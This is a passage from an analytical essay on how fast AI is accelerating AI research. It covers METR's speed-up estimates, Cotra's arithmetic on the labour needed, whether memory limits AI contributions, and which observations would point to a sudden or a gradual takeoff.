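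METR's main estimate, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI's contribution accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

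To double the pace of overall progress, researchers must get much more than twice as much work done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If the growth of compute hasn't changed, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

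Discovering algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the nine to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. In this calculation, memory could matter only by making AI labour more productive.

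The timing is consistent with memory contributing to faster progress. Anthropic announced its memory tool in September 2025, just before progress sped up, and gave Opus a million-token context window in February 2026. Agents that keep notes and work for longer are probably more useful to researchers. But Anthropic also improved its models in many other ways, and Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher on general capability than Opus 4.6 despite doing much worse at long-context retrieval. The public evidence does not separate the effect of memory from the effects of these other improvements.

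Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Readers outside the company can't check whether memory was among the possible bottlenecks METR considered.

The shape of the speed-up is also disputed. Mowshowitz notes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus, arrived, but that data from the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that the data also fit a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If that is right, part of the apparent acceleration is a one-off gain, most likely from the larger model.

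METR's finding counts against the strongest version of the binding-constraint argument, because research could hardly have sped up this much if poor memory prevented AI from contributing. A weaker version remains possible, because METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Those contributions may require better memory, or they may instead require better judgement.

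### Observations that should change a forecast

These observations would be reasons to expect a more sudden takeoff:

- A model with fixed weights keeps improving over hundreds of jobs in the same field, and its gains don't shrink as they did in the household tasks.
- Many copies of a model pool their experience, and each copy then does better than it could with its own records alone.
- A model learns an unfamiliar game as well from practice as a person does. *Hurtling through 2026* discusses a forecast about matching the win rate of a top player with 50 hours' experience of *Slay the Spire 2*, given a similar amount of practice, no guides in the training data and no software built for the game.
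- Each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less time than the last, and the change follows an improvement in memory.
- AI becomes better than people at most short research tasks but still can't run a project for several weeks. One missing ability would then be holding back a great deal of progress.

Other observations would be reasons to expect a more gradual one:

- Each increase in usable memory adds about the same amount to success on long jobs, or less than the increase before.
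- Researchers at an AI company get nearly as much help from a model when they turn off its memory tools and limit its context window.
- Agents given a complete record of a project still choose the wrong experiments, which would suggest that judgement limits them more than memory does.
- The cost of using tens of millions of tokens falls slowly, so that only a few valuable projects can afford it at first.

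The comparison with memory tools turned off would be the most informative about current systems, because it keeps the weights fixed and measures useful research directly. AI companies could run it now. Outside researchers would have to rely more on public benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.
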